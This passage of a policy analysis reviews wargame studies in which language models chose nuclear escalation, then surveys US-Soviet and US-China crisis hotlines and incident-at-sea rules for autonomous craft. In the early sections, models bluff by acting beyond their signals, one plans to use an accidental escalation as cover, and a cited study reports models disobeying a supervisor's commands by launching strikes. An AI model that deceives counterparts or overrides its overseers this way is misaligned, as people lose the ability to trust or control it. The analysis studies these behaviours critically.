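On every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's move, and then chooses a signal of what it intends to do and an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides act at the same time. The 30 options range from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models see only descriptions of the options, but Payne gives each one a number, from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450. At nuclear levels, every action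 has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knows the escalation was accidental.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 | Actions that matched its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

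(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

Payne reports battlefield nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of all-out nuclear attack in 76%. King's College London, his university, repeats both figures in its summary, *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

The 95% figure is less reliable than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, and describes actual use as less common. He also counts every action numbered 450 or above as use, although the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. He reports three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If we count each side of each game separately, the models reached 450 in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%. That is still a high rate of nuclear escalation, given that no government has used a nuclear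 weapon in war since 1945.

Nuclear pressure seldom made the opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but Payne's 25% figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including alerts. For actions at 450 or above, he gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

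All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the accident rule raised. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate to all-out war. It adds that both games ended at once, so nobody could see what would have happened after the players learned of the mistake. The first objection is fair, since Payne also writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. But he attributes both cases to accidents in the main text, and he thinks the model's training was still restraining it.

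### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory when it expired won. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in only one of its six open-ended appearances (counting both sides of the game against itself), but in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it was losing a contest for minerals on the final turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", made a limited nuclear strike and won.

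Chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models. If those wins had fallen at random, the probability that none would land among the four open-ended games is:

C(8,6) / C(12,6) = 28 / 924 ≈ 3%

The wording of the scenarios is a more serious rival explanation, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options because the regime's survival was at stake. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the game did not enforce the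 deadline. Those rounds would be a much better comparison, but the first-strike scenario is not among those he lists for the nine open-ended games.

The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking, and GPT-5.2 went through the same three stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. But a side that lost on the last turn had no later turn in which to recover. None of these experiments measured how fast one side's software reacted to the other's, so they provide no direct evidence that wars could escalate at machine speed.

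### A game that rewards escalation

Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. A state can even win by choosing all-out nuclear war, provided its opponent does not choose it on the same turn.

Payne's list of options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But under the game's unusual rules, a concession mostly just gives ground away, so the models may simply have learned how to win. No humans played the game, and human experts might have refused to concede too.

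Payne also considers the objection that Cold War briefings steered the models. He answers that every model played both sides and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave if both sides stood to lose everything in a nuclear war. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested, as they since have. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reasonably describes his paper as more carefully caveated than most of the headlines about it.

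The fictional setting may also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. The study therefore uses a game about an invented resource, "oranium", in which the model picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10 and level 10 is a nuclear launch. A model might refuse the plain question and still launch in the game. Neither response would show what a real adviser's software would recommend, because a real request would probably be less blunt than the question and more realistic than the game.

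### Bluffs and accidents

Payne says that the models used deception without being told to. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had signalled about three times in four, and Gemini half the time. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but in the middle range, around the first nuclear strike, 70% of them went further than it had signalled. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust to exploit it later.

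Some of that contrast comes from the measurement. Payne counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal, so a model that signals artillery exchanges (60) and then launches all-out conventional war (100) is scored as matching. Higher on the scale, adjacent steps are usually more than 50 points apart, so a difference of even one step usually counts as a mismatch.

The models' private reasoning is more direct evidence. Claude wrote that one of its escalations, which the opponent did not know was accidental, "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. After an accident of its own, Gemini planned to take advantage of having looked reckless. However, the simulation's design encouraged this kind of reasoning. The models had to give their signals and actions separately and judge each other's honesty on every turn, and one of the two leaders was described as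 cunning and unpredictable.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games. A model could publicly admit to one, but a rival would have had little reason to believe the admission.

### Does talking help?

Advocates of hotlines assume that rivals who can talk will escalate less. The most direct support comes from *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which used a much simpler game. In each round the models either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Giving them a public message channel made conflict less common, though it still broke out 42.5% of the time. The channel mainly reduced wars in which both sides struck at once. In the remaining wars, one side more often attacked while the other held back. Some players may have relied on false reassurances, but this pattern alone doesn't prove it.

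The crisis simulations do not show whether a hotline would reduce escalation. The simulated countries in Rivera and colleagues' study escalated even though they could exchange public and private messages, but the study had no version without messages for comparison. In Payne's simulation, players saw each other's signals only after both had acted, too late to prevent escalation on that turn. Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated after only 27% of them. But a hotline is mainly for explanation and reassurance, which this figure does not measure.

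None of these studies ran the same nuclear crisis with and without a hotline, though another study may have. That comparison is the evidence most needed to assess proposals for crisis communication. A useful trial would simulate an accident, let half the players explain it over a private line, and give some of those players evidence that the other side could check. Payne has published his code, which already includes accidents, so much of the work is done.

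### What a commander could learn from this

The studies show that recommendations can differ between models and can change with a few sentences in the prompt. They may also change under a deadline. An officer who has tried out one version in calm exercises therefore doesn't know what it, or its replacement, will recommend when time is short. Payne concludes that developers should test models with and without time pressure. As an easy precaution, the officer could also put the same question to a model in several ways.

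The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than those in Rivera's study. In its simulations, models deceived without being told to and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

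These experiments didn't test whether officers would follow a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officers would follow it with little thought, much as the Patriot crews followed their system's labels, but an experienced officer might instead reject a nuclear option at once. The models also commanded no real forces and nothing real was at stake, so their rates of nuclear use don't estimate the probability of nuclear war.

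In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 playing itself went 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal. If this difference carries over to real advice at all, a government trying to predict its rival would want to know which model the rival's staff consults, and few militaries would be willing to disclose that.

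## Crisis hotlines, from Moscow in 1963 to Beijing today

Governments have had crisis hotlines since 1963, though simulations have not settled whether a hotline calms a nuclear crisis. Washington and Moscow exchanged messages over theirs in several Cold War crises. Beijing has ignored or refused American calls in most of the cases US officials have described.

A hotline needs equipment that keeps working when ordinary lines are slow or cut. It also needs staff at both ends who are authorized to accept messages at any hour and know which leader to wake. The two governments have to agree on the format and language of messages, and test the line often enough to find faults before a crisis. Even then, the hotline only helps if the other government chooses to answer.

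### Washington and Moscow

When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct line. A long letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy had answered it, a tougher message arrived demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) quotes the ambassador's later recollection that he could only pray the messenger would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl".

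The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) the following June. The link used teleprinters, which type out messages sent over a wire, and had a radio circuit as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with four sets of machines to print it, so the recipient had to translate. Each government prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through the other's embassy in its capital. Both promised "prompt delivery" of any message to their head of government but did not promise to reply.

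The United States wanted to reserve the link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. One such emergency came on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet forces nearby could have concluded that the Americans were joining the war against Egypt, a Soviet partner. President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

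Johnson knew where his planes were going and why, and the Soviet fleet could see whether they did what he said. Both conditions would be harder to meet with software than with planes. We also don't know what Moscow would have done without the message. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline.

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed around the clock. The centers exchange notices about missile launches and other military matters in fixed formats. Because the staff handle routine traffic, they learn of a broken connection long before a crisis.

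In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the arrangement to cyber incidents. The centres could now pass on questions about a suspicious intrusion, and a separate telephone line connected the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. According to American press reports, the White House used the centres' cyber channel on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to warn Moscow against interfering in the vote. The White House later said it had seen no increase in hostile cyber activity on election day. The message may not have been the reason, since Obama had already warned Putin in person in September.

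The cyber channel is the closest precedent for an AI incident line, because technical staff can use it without involving a president. But the 2016 message was an accusation, and an AI line would also have to carry admissions that a government's own system has broken into somebody else's network. Neither side is publicly known to have used the cyber channel that way.

### The lines to Beijing

In April 1998, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents. It went into operation during President Clinton's visit to China that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, connects defence ministers and senior officers. The Pentagon announced it on 29 February 2008 after years of talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Another line, dating from 2016, covers cybercrime.

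*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) describes the first call on the defence link, in April 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, and they agreed on the value of "substantive dialogue".

Later calls seldom got much further, according to David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon. In *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023), he says that Chinese staff answered for tests and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they said they would check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen".

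The rules of the link make refusal easy. The two militaries added a crisis procedure in 2015, and the USC US-China Institute has published its text. The caller submits a written request with the names, the reason and a proposed time, normally with 48 hours' notice, though a crisis request doesn't need it. Knickmeyer describes the 48 hours as time for the other side to respond. The receiving side should answer in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", so it can take almost a day to refuse and still follow the procedure. The text sets no shorter limit for a crisis. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else. The procedure is voluntary.

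### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 100 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 lost its nose and landed at a military airfield on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, tried to reach the foreign ministry that morning, but nobody took his calls. He recalls in The Wire China (2026) that the ministry summoned him at about 9 pm. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, gives the time as 7 pm, "almost 12 hours after the event", in an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, Tang (2009), then China's foreign minister, writes that the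 collision happened at 9:07 am, so Prueher's time is closer to Johnson's "almost 12 hours" than Johnson's own.

Tang writes that a senior official, Zhou Wenzhong, hurried to meet Prueher that day and lodge a protest, and he mentions no period of silence. An American statement at three that afternoon angered Tang because it demanded the return of the crew and plane without mentioning the missing Chinese pilot. Johnson says that Washington went public before it had received any response from Beijing, and that Chinese officials resented this and thought the matter belonged at a much higher level, perhaps between presidents. Neither Johnson nor Prueher mentions a call on the presidential line, which was by then three years old.

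Several years later, Chinese participants at a seminar in Beijing explained the silence to Admiral Dennis Blair, who had commanded US forces in the Pacific at the time. They told him that officials "just hadn't figured out what to do". Beijing had received five reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the party and the governor, and no two matched. Johnson adds that the foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and that most senior leaders were out of town that morning planting trees.

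Contact with the ministry did not give American officials contact with the military. The ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but American officials got it only late on the third. According to a Hoover Institution essay, most analysts thought the military also controlled what China's leaders heard about the cause of the collision. Johnson says the process "virtually stopped" when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, although Tang writes that Jiang had put then Vice-President Hu Jintao in charge.

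The two sides settled the matter with a letter they negotiated line by line. In *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) wrote on 11 April that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. Beijing called this an apology, but Washington said it wasn't one. A live call between leaders might easily have produced a clearer statement that was less useful for settling the dispute.

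An earlier channel had also failed. A few weeks before the collision, Blair had sent a warning through the US defence attaché that Chinese pilots were flying dangerously close. He never found out whether the warning got beyond the first meeting.

### The 2022 suspension and the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing then cut off several kinds of military contact, including talks between regional commanders. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing also suspended the hotline, and that the two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023. Beijing still answered at least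 one request for a call during that period.

That request came on 4 February 2023, just after a US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, "immediately after" the shootdown, according to its statement in the South China Morning Post. Beijing declined. On 9 February its defence ministry said that by attacking the airship, the United States had "failed to establish the required atmosphere" for a conversation, China Daily reported.

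China refused the military call but still complained formally to the US embassy, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that week that the Chinese military was "not answering that call", and he accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to show its mood. Washington had just cancelled a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. A visit is less urgent than a crisis call, but both governments withheld contact because they thought the other had behaved badly.

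The other publicly known cases point mostly the same way:

| Year | Situation | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | EP-3 collision | Ambassador calls the foreign ministry | A meeting about 12 hours after the collision |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | Officials telephone, and "it just rang" | A conversation some 24 hours later |
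| 2016 | A Chinese ship takes a US underwater drone | Radio messages ask for it back | The ship acknowledges them, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the American election | Milley calls his counterpart | The counterpart takes the call |
| 2021 | A dispute over who should talk to whom | Three attempts to reach China's top officer | No answer |
| 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Austin and Milley try their counterparts | No contact |
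| 2023 | Balloon shootdown | Austin requests a secure call | Refusal |

In the 2021 case, Beijing replied through a state newspaper that it had offered Austin a conversation with the defence minister, The San Juan Daily Star reported. A call to the wrong rank could therefore fail before anyone discussed its subject. The 2009 call went from the US command in the Pacific through the embassy in Beijing to Chinese officials, military sources told The Washington Times (2020).

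The list probably makes the hotlines look worse than they are. Frustrated officials have a reason to tell reporters about an unanswered call, while a call that resolves a problem may stay secret for decades. Most of these accounts also come from the American side.

In the 2020 success, unlike the other cases, China was the side that was afraid. US officials learned, partly through unofficial Track 2 contacts, that the Chinese military expected a surprise attack. Milley reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Freeman and McFarland infer that Beijing welcomes a call when it thinks American military action may be imminent. After the balloon shootdown, the Americans had already acted, and a call would mostly have let Austin explain himself. One success is weak evidence for a rule, but the 1999 and 2001 cases fit the same pattern.

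### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese officials' reluctance comes from more than slow bureaucracy. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. If both militaries can reliably manage a collision, the Americans can operate there at less risk. On this view, a crisis line also makes those operations look normal. Michael Green, who advised two US administrations on Asia, describes much the same fear in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

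The complaint continues. After maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military issued a statement that praised communication but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

Chinese scholars also point to unequal power. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Some Chinese strategists go further and treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which would leave little reason to use a hotline to reassure the other side.

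American officials reply that the flights take place in international airspace, that they will continue, and that silence only makes an accident more dangerous. According to Blair, the United States stopped its flights for a couple of months after the 2001 collision, but resumed them with fighters nearby. Tang complains that American reconnaissance near China's coast goes back to the founding of the People's Republic, long before any hotline existed, so the hotlines cannot have caused the flights, though they could still lead the United States to conduct them more boldly.

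A hotline that encourages bolder flights would leave both countries less safe only if the added collisions outweighed the lower chance that each one leads to fighting. Let n be the number of flights, p the chance of a collision on each flight, and q the chance that a collision leads to fighting. The expected number of fights is n × p × q. If a reliable line cuts q in half, that number rises only if n × p more than doubles. Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence of an increase close to that size.

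Beijing objects to the flights themselves as well as to the risk of war, so this calculation only partly addresses its concerns. If the hotline halves q and the Americans fly 50% more often, with p unchanged, the danger of fighting falls by a quarter, but China has more American aircraft off its coast. Beijing could understand the arithmetic and still refuse. Uncrewed aircraft may sharpen the disagreement, since a government that risks no crew has one less reason to hold back.

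### The Chinese military and AI

Gregory Allen, who directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022) that the Defense Department twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of AI while he worked there. Both times, the Chinese military refused to put the subject on the agenda.

Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats and a retired senior official were publicly calling for cooperation on AI risk, and a Chinese colonel had written in an American newspaper that the two countries would need more rules for it. Allen thinks China was getting credit for wanting a dialogue without having to hold one. He adds that talks with diplomats are a poor substitute because China's military belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government, so the foreign ministry cannot speak for it with much authority.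 Americans had already learned this while waiting to see the EP-3's crew.

Allen's account comes from one participant on one side, and he noted that the US government had not publicly acknowledged the refusals. He gives no Chinese explanation for them, but suggests that Beijing had little incentive because Washington already published a good deal about its own safety work.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments have since begun official AI talks, and that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line in September 2026. Ordinary military contacts have recovered too. Pete Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed in November 2025 to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. In August 2026 the US Pacific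 commander met the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. A month later Beijing said the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention.

On 2 and 3 November 2026, officials from the US and Chinese militaries met in Washington as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but it was only the fourth since the two sides created the group in 2020. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), stresses avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), adds that the group discussed "additional channels". Neither account mentions AI. The additional channels might cover it, but the accounts do not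 show that the Chinese military has dropped the refusal Allen described.

The participants were also fairly junior. A Pentagon principal director met a senior colonel, and neither would decide whether a minister takes a call. Their superiors may now be more willing to take calls. Later in November, at a summit in Shenzhen with the American and Russian presidents, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But Beijing has often negotiated such arrangements in calmer periods, as it did with the presidential line after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. The new memorandum will get its first real test when an American ship or aircraft next does something Beijing considers provocative.

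### Why calls fail, and what AI changes

Technical faults explain very little of the American record with hotlines to Beijing. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, told Knickmeyer that the equipment was not the issue. AI might make such faults more common, because a convincing imitation of a general's voice could cast doubt on a real call, and an uncontrolled AI agent in a military network could damage the line. Neither has happened to a hotline. Ruhl recommends a text-only channel, which would be easier to protect, and using text would also prevent voice imitation.

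Organisational failures are more common, and AI probably makes them worse. Freeman and McFarland write that in the Chinese system, a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Everyone therefore waits until top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. In 2001 the leaders also had to reconcile five accounts of a collision between two crewed aircraft. After an AI incident, they would need engineers to examine the software, and perhaps a private company to admit that the software was its own. Washington would have the same difficulty, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach suggests.

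Prueher told Zhou that a slow propeller plane cannot overtake a jet fighter and ram it, an argument from physics that any pilot in either country could assess. Zhou rejected it anyway. An ambassador explaining why navigation software had turned a drone left would have no argument that simple, and might not understand the real explanation.

As a modest remedy, Ruhl proposes a text line with a "received" button, which would let a duty officer acknowledge a message without giving a formal reply. The caller would know the message had arrived, and the officer would not have committed the government to anything. After an AI incident, the acknowledgement would also allow time to check what had happened before anyone issued a denial.

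An acknowledgement can't overcome a political decision to stay silent. The Chinese ship that took the American underwater drone in 2016 acknowledged the radio messages but kept the drone, which China returned a few days later. For such failures, Freeman and McFarland suggest quieter channels that neither side would think of suspending, such as regular low-profile meetings, a non-partisan American coordinator who stays in post when a new president takes office, and more Track 2 contacts.

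AI could make political refusals to answer a hotline more or less likely. Losing a machine should cause less anger than losing a pilot, so a government may be more willing to take the call. But it may also find the caller's explanation harder to believe. Shane Osborn, who landed the EP-3, thinks that if he and his crew had died, Americans might have concluded that China shot them down. If the plane had been uncrewed, the best American evidence would have been data from an aircraft sitting on a Chinese runway.

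## Rules for military encounters, and proposals to extend them to autonomous systems

Some rival navies have agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and a captain can follow such rules without waiting for anyone to answer a hotline. The best-known example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Several researchers want to extend its approach to uncrewed craft.

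### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one and began to meet the US Navy far from shore. Crews shadowed each other at close range, aimed weapons at each other and cut across each other's paths. In May 1967, in the Sea of Japan, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the aircraft carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its crew.

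The United States proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the delegations needed only two rounds, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

Its central rule required ships operating near each other to "remain well clear to avoid risk of collision". The text set no specific distance, so each captain had to judge what was safe. Captains signalled their movements with flags, lights and sounds from existing international codes. They could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships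 or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and reviewed the incidents at annual meetings. Because these meetings were between navies, an admiral could complain about one captain's manoeuvre without starting a dispute between foreign ministries.

The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes one large gap in the treaty, which does not cover encounters between submarines. The United States insisted on leaving them out, presumably because submarines depend on staying hidden.

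### Why incidents fell

In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe. He draws on a 1985 study by Sean Lynn-Jones, which covers only the agreement's first 13 years.

Other changes in those years may have made dangerous encounters less common. The same Moscow summit produced the first limits on nuclear arsenals, and the two governments wanted better relations and might have restrained their captains anyway. The US fleet shrank by more than a third between 1968 and the mid-1970s, leaving fewer ships for the Soviets to encounter. Soviet crews were gaining experience on the open ocean, and the Soviet navy later kept its missile submarines in protected waters closer to home.

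Events after relations worsened help separate the agreement's effect from that of the political thaw. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea in spring 1980 to observe a Soviet exercise. The United States alleged six violations between 11 and 18 April and protested, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). After two more incidents, on 20 and 26 April, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. Soviet behaviour seems to have worsened along with relations, which suggests that politics explains part of the earlier improvement. But the Americans now had specific rules to cite and a Soviet attaché in Washington whose job included hearing the complaint.

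The agreement also covered only the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships inside Soviet territorial waters, where the United States claimed a right of passage.

The agreement probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 11 other NATO countries that signed similar agreements with Moscow, so other navies evidently thought the idea was worth copying.

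Rules can also make a clash less deadly without preventing it. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020 they used fists and clubs. Shugart thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down, although both sides now regularly violate them.

### The American and Chinese rules

The United States and China have more agreements of this kind than the Americans and Soviets had, but they ask for less:

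| Agreement | Parties | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), 2014 | More than 20 navies, mostly around the Pacific | Voluntary rules on safe distance, radio calls, signals and mock attacks |
| Memorandum on rules of behaviour, 2014 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Use of CUES and the international collision rules when their forces meet |
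| Memorandum on notification, 2014 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Voluntary notice of major military activities |

The 1998 agreement between the United States and China set up meetings but no rules for encounters, and in 2001 an American EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The two countries agreed on rules in 2014, but Chinese warships still passed dangerously close to American ones in 2018 and 2023. The Americans and Soviets both wanted to operate in the open ocean, whereas Beijing wants American forces to leave the waters near China, so it has less to gain than Moscow did from making encounters safer.

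The meetings have also depended on politics. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, they stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that officers discussed "typical cases" of encounters at the November 2025 meeting in Hawaii. The Soviet and American navies did much the same at their annual reviews.

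In 2026, American and Chinese delegations met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. At both meetings they assessed how the rules of behaviour had worked, and in Shanghai they settled the topics for 2027, according to Global Times. The American delegation in Shanghai included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard, so people who deal with real encounters took part. The Chinese navy's accounts of the meetings do not mention uncrewed craft.

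### Proposals for autonomous craft

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for the air and sea. Their models were the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and maritime prize law, which European states developed between the 12th and 19th centuries for warships and privateers that spent long periods beyond the reach of orders. Prize law set out which ships captains could attack, how to mark their own and how to treat a captured crew. A drone without a working communications link likewise has only the instructions it left with.

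The agreement Horowitz and Scharre propose, which would not have to be legally binding, would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other forces. Governments would also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a way to raise questions, possibly including a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre suggest two separate measures as well. States could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, and they could keep them out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones and the routes of civilian airliners. They concede that the second measure would be hardest to agree on in disputed waters, where it would be most useful, because a government that keeps its drones out may appear to give up its claim.

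At least one Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, has supported the idea. In February 2020 he suggested that the two countries could draw on the 1972 agreement to develop confidence-building measures that would also cover military AI.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has looked at a wider range of measures. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) counted publishing a national AI doctrine as an early confidence-building measure, because a government can use it to signal to other states that it means to field safe systems. Most states had not published one. UNIDIR surveyed the risks in *AI and International Security* in 2023, then listed possible measures in a report by Puscas (2024). They include yearly talks between militaries about doctrine and about scenarios in which an autonomous system might cause escalation, a code of conduct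 for autonomous weapons with "rules of the road", a way to report incidents, and publication of lessons from testing.

UNIDIR discussed the list with diplomats in May 2024. One participant suggested a mechanism for signalling that a system is behaving unexpectedly. Another worried that AI has no agreed definition. Others replied that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

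Shugart puts more weight on the order of the steps. The United States would first join allied navies in announcing its own rules for uncrewed craft, then propose small amendments to its memoranda with China, and only later seek a fuller agreement. That agreement would include radio frequencies for crewed ships to contact uncrewed ones, and a promise not to blind a drone's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend almost all of it at any time.

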